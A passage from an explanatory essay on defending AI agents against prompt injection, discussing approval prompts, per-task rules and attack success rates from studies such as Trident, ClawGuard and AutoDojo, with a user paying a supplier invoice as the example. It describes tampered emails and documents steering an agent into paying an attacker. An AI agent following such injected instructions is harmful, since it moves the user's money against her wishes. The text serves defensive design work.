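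The payment is a harder test. The prompt "Pay £420 to account 12345678?" is specific, but Alice doesn't know whose account that is. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies a new difficulty with agents, which is that the action itself may not contain the information a person needs to judge it. Here, the prompt would also have to show that Alice paid the same supplier in March, to a different account.

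Approval should also cover only what she saw. Trident locks every detail of the call before prompting her, allows that call once and prompts her again if the agent repeats it. An "always allow payments" option would also let the agent pay next month's invoice without prompting her.

Specific prompts help only if they are rare. Trident asked the user for approval about once per task under attack, and fewer than one in ten of those requests showed the attacker's action. The paper estimates that if users wrongly approved a tenth of the requests that did show it, at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed. Yan's study suggests that users would approve more than a tenth.

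### Who writes the rules?

Writing rules for every task may take a lot of work, and the administrator who writes them can leave gaps. Trident also tested generic rules in place of its handwritten company rules. The generic rules allowed all reading and required a task rule or an approval for every change. With GPT-4.1, the system completed 52.5% of attacked tasks under the generic rules, compared with 54.2% under the handwritten ones, and users saw slightly more prompts. So a home user could probably manage without an administrator, though she would lose the limits that hold even when she approves something by mistake.

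A model can write the rules for each task. *ClawGuard* (2026) gives a model the user's request and asks it for the shortest list of websites, files and commands that the task requires. The user decides whether to approve doubtful commands. The model may misjudge what the user wants, but a stranger can't influence it through a document it hasn't read.

The loss of flexibility is a more serious objection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss. They argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and that developers should build narrower agents instead. Narrower agents suit a company with a fixed process for invoices better than they suit Alice, who bought an assistant so that she wouldn't need a separate program for each chore.

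On the 18 tasks in which the content determines which actions to take, Trident completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs, depending on the model. The main cause may be the models' mistakes rather than Trident's restrictions. Of 48 failures that the researchers examined, 45 came from a model choosing wrongly, misreading the content or stopping too soon, and only one from a need for text that Trident hides. Stronger models could complete many of the failed runs under the same restrictions.

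These limits can't make up for a request that leaves everything to the document. If Alice says "Do what Jane's email says" and someone has tampered with the email, no rule can always distinguish Jane's instructions from the attacker's. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended agent's banking tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the request specified everything. "Pay my usual supplier £420" takes Alice a few seconds longer to type than "deal with this invoice", but it gives the program a payee and an amount to check the payment against.
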